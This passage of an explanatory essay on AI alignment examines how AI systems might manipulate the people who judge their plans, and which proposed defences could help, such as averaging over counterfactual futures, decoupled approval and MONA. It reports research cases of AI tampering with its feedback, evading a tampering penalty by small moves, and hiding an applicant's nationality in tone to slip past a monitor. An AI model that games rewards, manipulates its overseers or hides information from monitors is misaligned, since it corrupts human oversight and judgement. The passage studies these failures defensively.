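In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that leading philosophers have proposed for free action. For example, he endorses the desires he acts on, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and can take moral reasons into account. Most people feel that he isn't responsible in case 1. Pereboom argues that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either.

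McKenna starts instead from case 4, where Plum can feel remorse, pride and resentment like anyone else. Whether this Plum is responsible is the question in dispute, so neither side may assume an answer. If the steps between the cases make no relevant difference, we should be equally undecided about case 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there.

Many of Pereboom's other critics say that one of the steps makes a difference. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) makes this argument about the direct control in case 1. McKenna is wary of such replies because Pereboom can usually repair the example. If natural causes can produce a free action, McKenna sees no reason in principle why scientists could not reproduce those causes artificially.

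The dispute between Pereboom and McKenna is a problem for the rule. Suppose that a delegate's judgement counts as her own only if she is responsible for it in this demanding sense, and that earlier causes determine what she thinks. Pereboom's argument then implies that no delegate's judgement is her own, while McKenna's reply leaves every case open. Neither gives the clear yes that the rule requires, even for someone with a normal life.

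The scheme depends on whether delegates' verdicts are evidence about the plans, not on whether the delegates deserve blame. It therefore matters whether someone chose their characters to get those verdicts. Suppose a thousand ordinary upbringings produce a thousand different people, and most of them approve of a plan. Their approval is some evidence about the plan. If scientists had instead searched those thousand characters for one that would approve, and created a delegate with it, her approval would show only that their search had worked.

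This separates programming from ordinary causes, but case 3 remains difficult. Parents and teachers also shape children partly to influence what they will later think. A religious school hopes its pupils will keep their faith, and a secular one may hope its pupils will question theirs. If all such shaping counted as an alarm, the rule would exclude everyone who had been to school.

### A line in European law

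Legislators sometimes have to draw a line without waiting for philosophers to agree. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, and the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

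- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

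The list of techniques developed much like the philosophical accounts. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. That proposal resembles the idea of bypassing reason. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to influences that people notice but can't resist, including some forms of pressure.

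Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters favor answers that use them. But incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion by whether the influence is open and whether it respects people's ability to decide for themselves. Consent can also matter. A system that teaches a foreign language by subliminal techniques is not manipulative if its users know how it works and freely agree to it.

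These criteria would help H₀ write more precise questions, but they don't provide a sharp line. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that authorities must assess each case individually. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

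The law also treats doubtful cases the opposite way from the rule. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, which favours the company in unclear cases. This makes sense for punishment, since an unjustified fine harms the company and other laws can still apply to a product the ban permits. H₀ has more reason to be strict, because rejecting a plan punishes nobody and accepting a corrupting one may be irreversible.

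The requirement of significant harm is another difference. The guidelines describe physical, psychological and financial harm, such as an injury or the loss of someone's savings. An AI could change what the deliberators value without harming them in any of these ways. The change itself would be a harm only if the new values were worse, and the scheme relies on the deliberators to judge that.

### Knowing all the facts

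The legal test also asks whether people could make an "informed decision". The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that we can rely much on this idea. In the forum discussion of the 2021 report, he objected that its approach seems to assume a judgement that people would reach if they knew all the facts. He thinks there are many ways to inform someone, not a single state of knowing all the facts, and that these can lead to different judgements even in mildly interesting cases.

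For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die, even though the two statements contain the same information. A surgeon who gives both must still give one first, so she can't inform the patient without choosing how to present the facts.

One response is to average people's judgements over many presentations. Steiner thinks this works only where people tend to converge on a few sensible answers. In other cases, people care about how they receive certain information and would call a simple average biased. When they don't converge at all, he would want the AI to notice that they are out of their depth and give their opinion little weight.

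Christiano replied that he is asking only for an AI that never gives an unambiguously bad answer. If some way of revealing the facts would lead a person to agree with the AI, and that agreement is defensible, the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad. He also pointed out that the reporter never has to say how good an outcome is. People may disagree about whether a diamond stayed in a room, but he considers this fairly different from disagreement about values. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge either way but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic.

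Steiner answered that this amounts to a case in which people would sometimes make catastrophic judgements, and he thinks such cases exist. They might do little harm if an AI only came across them by accident, but searching for plans that people will accept may push an AI towards the limits of people's judgement. Another participant agreed that people's beliefs can depend on how they came to hold them, but thought researchers could postpone this problem. Reporters also fail in cases where it makes little difference how people are informed or in what order, and researchers can solve those cases first.

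Postponing the problem is sensible when the aim is to build an honest reporter, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a group of deliberators. The standard for an acceptable answer is also much weaker than the standard for an acceptable plan. An answer is acceptable if one defensible way of presenting the facts would lead people to agree with it, while a clear yes requires that people would agree under every reasonable presentation.

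These standards can give very different results. Suppose there are 20 reasonable ways to explain a plan, and each leads people to the wrong verdict 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a plan needs approval under only one explanation, a bad plan has a 64% chance of passing. If it needs approval under all 20, bad plans almost never pass, but 64% of good plans fail. Christiano's requirement that the agreement be defensible would stop some of the bad plans, if people can tell a defensible agreement from one produced by a misleading explanation.

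Steiner's point about searching also weakens the claim that borderline cases are a sign of trouble and therefore rare in good worlds. They may be rare when nobody is looking for them, but a planner that gains from influencing its judges would often end up close to the edge of what they count as manipulation, just as a company minimizing its taxes often ends up close to the edge of what the law allows. Demanding a clear yes moves that edge to a safer place, since a plan that barely counts as clearly acceptable is better than one that barely avoids being clearly bad. But the planner would still benefit from any influence that people wrongly regard as clearly innocent.

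### When people want to change

Like unusual surgery, ordinary social life and disputes about free will, reflection itself can cause the rule to raise false alarms. If people think for centuries about what they want, they will probably end up with beliefs, relationships and perhaps bodies that H₀ would find strange. H₀ might be unable to say whether they are healthy or happy, even if their lives are excellent.

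Suppose that 80% of sound deliberations change people deeply and 20% leave them much as they were. Among corrupted deliberations, the figures are 90% and 10%. If H₀ rejects deliberations that change people deeply, 20% of sound deliberations pass and 10% of corrupted ones do. A pass then doubles the odds of soundness from 9:1 to 18:1, but H₀ has rejected 80% of the sound deliberations, probably including those in which people learned the most. If H₀ accepts deep change, every deliberation passes and H₀ learns nothing from a pass.

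The strict version can even be misleading, because some corruption works by preventing change. A chatbot that keeps a patient in his old patterns of thought, as in the earlier example from Carroll and colleagues, would pass easily. If 40% of corrupted deliberations left people as they were, corrupted deliberations would pass at twice the rate of sound ones. A pass would then lower the odds of soundness to 4.5 to 1.

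The chain of delegates avoids part of this problem because H₀ only has to judge tomorrow's candidate, who will rarely have changed so much that the answers become unclear. Later delegates can apply their own, better-informed idea of what counts as a clear yes. Even if every day gets a clear yes, the deliberation as a whole may not be sound.

H₀ could also allow changes that people have asked for. A woman who signs up for a Portuguese course wants to become a Portuguese speaker, and she has a good idea of what that involves. Allowing such changes would prevent many false alarms, although an AI might influence what people ask for. But much of what people learn comes from things they did not choose, such as an illness or a friend's chance remark. The scheme also depends on later delegates having moral ideas that nobody has thought of yet, and a delegate can't agree to those in advance.

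## Can comparing possible futures expose manipulation nobody understands?

Christiano and colleagues propose a way to counter subtle manipulation without having to define it. Their approach relies on such manipulation being rare by default and happening only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. If so, people could notice the result of that choice by comparing the actual future with other possible ones.

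### The paperclip advertisement

Their example is a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to have as many paperclips as possible has chosen it for its effect on one viewer. She watches it and notices nothing. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Nothing about how she reached this view looks wrong to her or to anyone else. An AI that scores outcomes by her considered conclusions would therefore count a world full of paperclips as a great success and have no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

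Before she watched it, however, she could have seen many others. She doesn't know how any of them would affect her values, so she doesn't mind which one she sees. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements and she ranks them all equal. After 999 of them, her later self values the paperclip world at 0 out of 100. After the marketer's, she values it at 100. The average is

(999 × 0 + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.1.

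The viewer who saw the marketer's advertisement differs from almost all her other possible selves. If the AI scores the paperclip world at 0.1 instead of 100, it gains nothing by helping her make paperclips, and it has a reason to keep the advertisement away from her. The low score requires only that she would probably have disliked the outcome if she had taken one of the other paths that looked just as good to her. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it is manipulative.

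In the chain of delegates, H₀ would hand the next judgement to a mixture of possible later selves. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be wise when any single person H₀ picks is unusually likely to choose badly.

Experimenters already make a similar comparison between groups of people. The researchers who tested slanted writing assistants compared people who used them with people who wrote alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talk to an AI with people who read flip cards. On health topics, participants reversed their beliefs more often with an explicitly steered model than with the cards or a model without explicit steering.

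These comparisons work without any theory of how the influence operates, but they require researchers to randomly assign many people to different conditions. The viewer lives only one future, so the AI would have to predict the other 999.

### Rare influences worth keeping

The average would be the same if the rare influence were a good one. Christiano and colleagues themselves give an example. Suppose people are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure, and a slightly different mixture has no obvious effect at first but very slowly drives them mad. An observer might never notice, because by the time the effects appear they are subtle and unlike anything the observer has experienced. If an AI compares 1,000 mixtures and only normal air keeps people sane, the average favours the conclusions that people reach when they go mad.

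In the forum discussion of the 2021 report, Wei Dai asked why the method would not also filter out good arguments, such as one a friend might make. For example, a woman who has never questioned slavery could have dinner with any of 1,000 people whose company she would enjoy equally. If only one of them, a friend, would make the argument that convinces her slavery is wrong, her change of mind is exactly as rare as the viewer's love of paperclips.

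| What varies | Result in 999 futures | Result in the other future | Which result should guide the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | The viewer sees no value in a paperclip world | She devotes herself to paperclips | The common one |
| The air | People slowly go mad | People stay sane | The rare one |
| The dinner companion | The woman accepts slavery | She rejects it | The rare one |

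A rare result can still be good evidence that someone selected it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a marketer is choosing a woman's advertisements to make her love paperclips, and that such a marketer always succeeds. Without a marketer, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the advertisement that would have this effect. If she comes to love paperclips, the odds that a marketer chose her advertisements rise from 1:99 to about 10:1. But a friend may also have spent weeks thinking about which argument would persuade her, so evidence of selection doesn't show whether someone was helping or manipulating her. A close fit can also arise without anyone selecting it, as it did between people and the air, which they need because their ancestors evolved in it.

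The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories presents the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards for judging an AI's influence on people, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each standard either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. In many settings, only an AI that did nothing could satisfy the overly cautious standards.

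Christiano accepted Dai's point about arguments. He replied that the method, if it worked well, would filter out anything in the environment that significantly changes people's values, unless they specifically want it. For example, people specifically want to work out what to eat, so the AI would not treat food as just one of many arrangements of atoms they could swallow. They can also have preferences about which arguments they hear. If the woman wants to hear her friend's views on slavery, she no longer ranks the 1,000 dinners equally, and the AI should not average over all of them.

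This doesn't help if she can't decide whether her friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even define the difference. Christiano doubted that the method would give an AI any reason to clarify the difference for her. She would need other protection, such as reflecting alone or talking only to people she trusts.

Dai said this made sense, but he had first thought the proposal was more ambitious. He suggested clarifying that the scheme does not both block manipulation and let helpful arguments through, or that it would need additional ideas to do so.

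Good arguments may do better over a long deliberation, because people can come across them in many ways. Friends repeat them, and other thinkers rediscover them. If the woman has a 10% chance each year of hearing a convincing case against slavery, 41% of her possible selves will have heard it after five years and 96% after thirty. The average then moves towards the right answer. The paperclip advertisement, however, may work only in one exact form and at one moment.

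Averaging therefore favours conclusions that people can reach by many routes. It delays conclusions that depend on one person's unusual insight, some of which may never become common. It also favours bad ideas that spread easily, and manipulators who can keep trying.

### Manipulators who want the same thing

The average stays at 0.1 only if few possible selves come to love paperclips. Christiano said it would not be too far-fetched for many manipulators to push a person in the same direction. For example, many companies that sell AI advice would gain if people trusted that advice more than their own judgement.

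Suppose manipulators succeed in 400 of the 1,000 futures, and the viewer's later self values the manipulators' preferred outcome at 100 in those futures and at 0 in the rest. The average value is then 40. If all 1,000 later selves value an alternative at 30, the AI will choose the manipulators' outcome, even though 600 of the later selves see no value in it.

The AI could use the median, the middle value when all the verdicts are put in order. It would stay at 0 until the manipulators succeeded in half of the futures. But a good argument would also not change the median until it had convinced about half of the woman's possible selves.

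In his first objection, Dai imagined that in most possible worlds, unaligned AIs negotiate and agree to pursue a weighted average of their goals. Most of the advertisements a person might see would then promote the same merged goals. He added that filtering out manipulation by comparing worlds would give the AIs an extra incentive to merge.

Both men later noted that this objection rested on a misunderstanding. Dai thought the comparison was between different values an AI might have. Christiano meant a comparison between the different advertisements that an AI with given values considered before settling on one that would work. Even for a merged AI, most of these advertisements would presumably fail to convert the viewer, so her conversion would still stand out.

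Christiano's first reply also raised a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on the misunderstanding. Suppose two AIs both try to manipulate the viewer, and if one fails, the other succeeds. Changing one AI's decision then makes no difference to what she believes, so comparing the two futures doesn't expose the manipulation. Christiano hoped to solve this by varying all the decisions at once. He didn't know whether that was realistic, but thought it was not much harder than varying a single decision, which he already considered tough.

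For example, suppose each AI has 1,000 advertisements, only one of which works, and both choose that one. If we vary only the first AI's choice, the second AI still converts the viewer in all 1,000 futures, so the average is 100. If we vary both choices, only 1,999 of the 1,000,000 combinations include at least one successful advertisement, so the average falls to about 0.2.

Varying everyone's decisions would similarly reduce the average of 40 if the manipulators had succeeded in those 400 futures by choosing their advertisements carefully. But friends, teachers and authors also choose carefully, and if the AI replaced their choices with arbitrary ones too, it would remove much of their good influence.

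The result also depends on which options the AI counts as alternatives. Suppose a marketer's software searches a million advertisements and finds the only ten that work, and the marketer picks one of them. The average is 100 over the shortlist of ten but 0.001 over the original million. The AI must therefore trace the marketer's choice back to before the selection began, which may be difficult if several people and programs contributed to the selection.

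### Asking about what did not happen

All these comparisons require answers to counterfactual questions, such as "What would she have thought of paperclips if she had seen a different advertisement?" An AI choosing among its own plans already has to predict their consequences, and people can ask about those predictions. Christiano and colleagues consider this case relatively easy.

It is harder to ask about the decisions of other agents. To forecast the viewer's life, the predictor needs to know which advertisement the marketer will show her and what effect it will have, but it may never work out the effects of the other 999. Christiano and colleagues think the AI must in some sense be reasoning about such alternatives, but say that getting the answers may require a step beyond eliciting its knowledge. They find it fairly plausible that this problem would remain open even if narrow elicitation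 worked. They also knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they could not tell whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

Training a reporter to answer such questions would be difficult, because people cannot observe how the viewer's life would have gone after seeing a different advertisement. They could check some answers with randomised experiments, but these measure average effects on groups, not what would have happened to a particular person.

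The questions can also be unclear. A skilled marketer would not show an advertisement that he knew would fail, so people have to specify what would make him do so. He might choose at random, or he might be less skilled. But a less skilled marketer might have gone out of business years ago, and then much more than one advertisement would be different.

### When the attacker reasons better

If the protecting AI is as good at predicting people as the attacker is, it has an easier task. The attacker must search through many advertisements to find one that works. The AI only has to predict the effect of the advertisement the attacker chose and compare it with the effects of a sample of the others.

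This advantage disappears if the attacker is much better at prediction than the AI. The AI might expect all 1,000 advertisements to leave the viewer indifferent to paperclips. The marketer's advertisement would then look like the rest, and the AI would let the viewer watch it. If the AI discovered its mistake five years later, the viewer would already be a committed paperclip maker and might be giving it instructions.

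Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case lies between these two. The AI knows that an adversary exists and roughly how it plans, but can't work out which particular actions the adversary considered. Like the club player who expects Magnus Carlsen to win, the AI might still forecast that the viewer will come to love paperclips because someone wants her to. They hope it could use the same abstract reasoning to conclude that she probably wouldn't love them otherwise, which they call plausible but far from certain.

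*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict changes of belief. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making users dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the whole conversation.

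The correlation between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model's typical error was about 20 points. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a model that predicted the average change for everyone would have done only slightly worse. Information about the participants' backgrounds and personalities did not consistently improve the predictions.

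An error of 20 points could easily hide a push of 10 points, though not a conversion from 0 to 100. Overt persuasion, which a careful attacker would avoid, may also be easier to predict. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate (a correlation of 0.54) when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its messages to the user. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because the chatbot's strategy was easier to recognise.

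The same experiment supports looking at outcomes instead of tactics. The researchers tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine scores. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Searching for manipulative language would therefore have done little to help identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most.

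This study used models that are now well behind the best ones, and it measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. Predicting someone's values five years ahead is much harder, but an attacker who plans that far ahead faces the same difficulty. Attackers can also learn by trial and error, as the chatbots trained on users' approval did, but this is slow if they have to wait five years to see each result.

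### What should people compare their future with?

To handle the air case, Christiano and colleagues add a presumption for familiar conditions. The AI still starts by favouring what happens on average across many situations, but a good argument can override the average, such as that one situation most resembles the environment in which humans have lived. The AI only has to reason that people and groups should, where possible, keep living in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, and it can do this without understanding why unusual air drives people mad. If new conditions are unavoidable, it should look for the ones most similar to the old.

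They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened by default, because the default may already include manipulators. For example, if the viewer does nothing unusual, she sees the marketer's advertisement.

Christiano and colleagues expect this problem to be easier than manipulation because no intelligent adversary is choosing what is in the air. An unsure AI can be cautious, for instance by shielding people from some changes or agreeing with other AIs to make changes slowly. They see this as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than a problem with alignment itself.

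The presumption gives the right answer about the air if people keep the air as it is and average only over the advertisements. The same approach should work for food, sleep and daylight, because people have long experience of the conditions in which they can think clearly.

It settles much less about arguments. People have always talked with friends over dinner, so the AI should let the woman do the same. But it must also decide whether to hold her friend's words fixed or average over what other guests might have said. Her new view of slavery counts if the AI holds those words fixed, but almost disappears if it averages. We can't decide this by looking at the historical environment, since it contained demagogues as well as reformers. The presumption would also count against any new kind of adviser, even a very good one.

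The closest formal version of the proposal comes from research on recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the preferences that a recommender would produce with those that users would develop "naturally". Ideally, natural preferences would be those of users who could see and consider all the available content. No such users exist, so the paper approximates natural preferences by simulating those that users would develop if a recommender chose items at random.

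They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The researchers then trained a second version with a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. It scored 5.28 on engagement, down from 7.49 for the first version. But judged by the users' natural preferences, its recommendations scored 4.57, up from −1.09.

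This shows that an AI can learn to avoid unwanted influence without identifying how that influence works, at least in a simple simulation. But the comparison was less reliable when it used predictions of users' preferences instead of their true ones. In one test, the unpenalised recommender had a predicted total score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36, while the penalised one had a predicted score of 15.15 and a true score of 15.52. The predictions still ranked the two correctly, but the predicted score was much too high for the unpenalised recommender, which manipulated users.

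Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method also penalises changes that may be harmless. A random baseline is reasonable for recommendations in a news feed but would be terrible for the air, where it would mean a random mixture of gases.

Another possible baseline is a process that people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens receive balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Organisers record their opinions before and after. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models about policy proposals from earlier polls, 65 in all. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. Participants who talked to the models about travel instead showed no sign of this.

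On this standard, a rare argument can count as a good influence if it would also persuade people in a fair discussion, so the woman's new view of slavery might pass. But average shifts in opinion can match while other effects differ. The polls brought people's opinions closer together, while the conversations with AI left them slightly further apart. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that an AI may change minds by quite different means even when the results match, and they advise against training models to match the polls. The method also needs a poll on each question, so it can't be used to judge ideas that nobody has thought of yet.

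Averaging over advertisements makes the AI's goal depend less on which one the viewer happens to see. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies a stronger version of this property. It calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what the AI learns about its goal depends entirely on background facts about the environment. An AI whose learning process lacks this property may steer its learning in a particular direction even when doing so is guaranteed to be worse by the standard of every goal it might have.

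But the paper notes that designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a lot in advance. If the AI is to learn its goal by asking a parent, they have to define "asking" and "parent". To protect the viewer, they would have to specify which futures are equally acceptable, whose decisions to vary and which conditions to keep fixed. These choices affect which changes of mind will count, and H₀ would have to make at least the first of them before the later, wiser delegates exist.

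## Can the incentive to manipulate be removed instead?

Averaging over futures is meant to cancel out manipulation that succeeds in some of them. People could also change how they score the AI's plans, so that the AI gains nothing by changing the deliberators.

Removing the incentive would leave less for the honest answers to certify. In the earlier example of a check that misses 20 corrupting plans out of 1,000, the AI chooses one of those 20 because they score best. If corrupting the judges doesn't raise a plan's score, the AI is no more likely to choose one of the 20 than someone picking at random from the plans that pass the check. The odds are then 45 to 1 that the deliberators stay sound.

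### One choice, scored three ways

Suppose an AI can spend a town's money either on a clinic or on a campaign that teaches residents to see illness as good for their character. Three groups of judges rate both results from 0 to 10.

| Judges | Clinic | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The people living with each result | 8 | 9 |
| Today's residents, looking at predictions | 7 | 2 |
| Residents of a third future that has neither | 8 | 1 |

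The people in the first row give a hindsight evaluation, judging a plan after it has happened, while they live with its results. The campaign wins under this evaluation because its residents no longer mind being ill. Today's residents give a foresight evaluation, judging the predicted results before the AI acts. The residents of the third future give a decoupled evaluation, meaning they are not part of the outcomes they judge. Foresight evaluation is normally decoupled too, because a plan can't change people who judge it before it begins.

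A more skilful campaign might raise its own residents' rating from 9 to 10. It would then score higher when judged in hindsight, but the other judges would still give it 2 and 1. In the earlier example of an AI dividing its effort, decoupling would remove the term for influence from the verdict, so the AI would put all 100 units into improving the world.

Christiano and colleagues rely on this idea in their 2021 proposal, in which nobody scores the future they live in. The judges would learn about other futures by asking today's AI what it predicts, just as the SmartVault's owner learns about a plan. The researchers think this can probably work, but they expect serious complications.

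One difficulty is choosing the judges. If the residents of the two futures judged each other, the campaign could teach its residents to despise clinics. If they then gave the clinic a 1 and the clinic's residents gave the campaign a 2, the campaign would win without impressing anyone outside it. Using the same panel for every plan prevents this. But if the panel lives in a future that the AI helps to shape, the AI may still be able to influence its members or affect who they are.

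### How hindsight creeps back

Honest answers to narrow questions don't make hindsight evaluation safe. Five years after the paperclip advertisement, the viewer is alive, well and free, and she thinks the paperclip world is wonderful. Every answer about her safety would be reassuring, but she would have rejected this future if she had seen it before watching the advertisement. In the forum discussion that followed the 2021 report, one researcher argued that the protection comes from judging futures in advance, and that people could lose that protection without noticing.

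They might lose it by deferring to people in the future. A realistic future may contain technologies, ideologies and social norms that make no sense to today's judges. Christiano agreed that the paperclip example is too easy in this respect. He and his colleagues call the realistic bad outcome "flourishing-prime" because it is so hard to tell apart from flourishing. Judges who can't make sense of a future may ask only whether the people in it are happy, and manipulation can make people happy.

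In the town, today's residents might mix their own ratings with those of the future residents who would live with each result. The campaign would score higher than the clinic once the future residents' ratings made up more than five-sixths of the mixture. The procedure would still look like foresight, because today's residents would give the final score before the AI acted.

Relying on written reports has the same effect. If the predictor forecasts only the evaluation that future people will write, today's judges have no other evidence. Filming the writers reading their reports aloud adds nothing, and an honest reporter could truthfully confirm that the writers meant every word. The judges need more basic evidence, such as footage of daily life, which an AI could fake only by blatant tampering that narrow answers can expose. Christiano wants this evidence to include people living normally,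 eating normal food and breathing normal air.

Future people could instead judge futures other than their own. Their judgments would still be decoupled, but those futures might puzzle them as much as they puzzle us. Christiano accepted that their task would be very similar to ours, but he thinks they would have an advantage because they would have had more time to learn. He hopes they would know everything that an AI from 2022 knew.

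### Choosing influences in advance

The researcher in the forum discussion concluded that people need much better foresight evaluations, perhaps with help from AI systems that debate each other. Christiano disagreed mainly about how hard the evaluations have to be. He thinks they would ideally resemble the decisions people already make about what to do tomorrow. People's reasoning would not have to improve as fast as the AI's, because the AI would defend them while they took their time.

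He would also prefer people to choose in advance what they want to be influenced by, rather than judge whether each of the AI's actions is manipulative. A woman might list her sister, two newspapers and a weekly philosophy class. She can do this without defining manipulation, and her list excludes tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The reporter can answer whether a message from outside the list reached her, even if it can't detect manipulation.

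Manipulation can still reach her through people on the list. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the worry that social influences are hard to sort. People develop their views largely through contact with others, but they also compete with one another, and some may use AI advisers to get their way. If the woman regularly talks to 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of using an AI adviser to persuade her, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them does. Taking all 20 off the list would protect her from this but leave her with hardly anyone to discuss ideas with.

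Christiano isn't confident that people would choose well even if AI posed no threat. Becoming the kind of person one would want to defer to is hard in any case.

### Rating actions the AI did not take

Researchers have also tried to build decoupling into training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns from a supervisor's ratings but can tamper with them. In the paper's method, the AI draws two actions at each step, independently of each other. It carries out one and learns only from the supervisor's rating of the other.

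For example, suppose an assistant can do its job, which deserves a rating of 1, or hack the rating system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to the next rating. If it always asks for a rating of the action it has just taken, doing the job gets a rating of 1 and hacking gets 10. Now suppose it draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, and hacks half the time. Hacking then adds an average of 5 points to the rating of either action. Doing the job averages 6 and hacking averages 5, so training moves the assistant towards doing its job.

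Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game in which an AI collects apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the AI could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
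| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the AI could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training the AI to seek approval only for its next action, which gave it no reason to go looking for the blocks. It still tampered when it came across them, and decoupling reduced this further. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the AI learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

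The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Manipulating people is often more selective. For example, a paperclip advertisement makes its viewer favour only paperclip plans. If hacking added its 10 points only to ratings of hacking, then in the example hacking would average 5 points and the job would average 1. The job would average more than hacking only if the assistant hacked less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise only their own ratings "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that their method may still work when such actions are rare.

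The supervisor in this experiment was a program that already had good estimates of each action's value. People may find it harder to rate actions that nobody has taken, because they have to imagine the results.

### Ignoring the effect on people

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (Farquhar et al., 2022) proposes a way to remove the reward for changing a chosen part of the world. The method scores each action as if that part had developed as it would have under a default action. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path would earn 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

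If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path. A score of this kind would give it no reason to rescue him either. Similarly, an AI that scored plans as if the deliberators' judgement followed a default course would have no incentive to corrupt them, but also none to protect them from the paperclip marketer. Outside judges avoid this problem because they can see that a plan leaves people obsessed with paperclips and score it lower.

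Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender system. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them a little.

Outside judges can't prevent accidents of this kind either. In the earlier example of a thousand plans, the winner typically gained nearly 5 points from its accidental effect on the judges. If outside judges gave the scores, this bias would disappear, but the winning plan would still change the people inside it. It would make them easier to please about as often as it made them harder to please. The danger is greater when the same thing is both useful and corrupting. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of content that a user finds especially interesting, given his current views, and that also radicalises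 him. An AI could choose this content only because he would find it interesting, and radicalise him anyway.

### Short-sighted training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of training an AI on one step at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible, even if nobody understands why it helped. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its immediate reward, which can include a supervisor's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The AI can therefore learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps make sense to the supervisor.

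They tested MONA with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented loan applications. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In this data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model could score higher by passing the nationality along. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

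With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but raised doubts about an otherwise identical English teacher. With MONA, it did not do this, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

The researchers then changed the source of approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and scoring the rewriting step by the result. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. This resembles hindsight creep, because approval that depends on results rewards whatever produces good results, including tricks the supervisor hasn't noticed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders might spot the hidden signal and bet on a high score without telling anyone why.

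MONA still leaves the AI with an incentive to mislead the supervisor about the current step. It removes the training reward for an advertisement that takes effect in five years, but not for a speech that wins over the judges on the spot. It also gives up good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. This limitation matters for the delegation scheme, which is supposed to let an AI use plans that people today can't follow and still compete with unaligned rivals.

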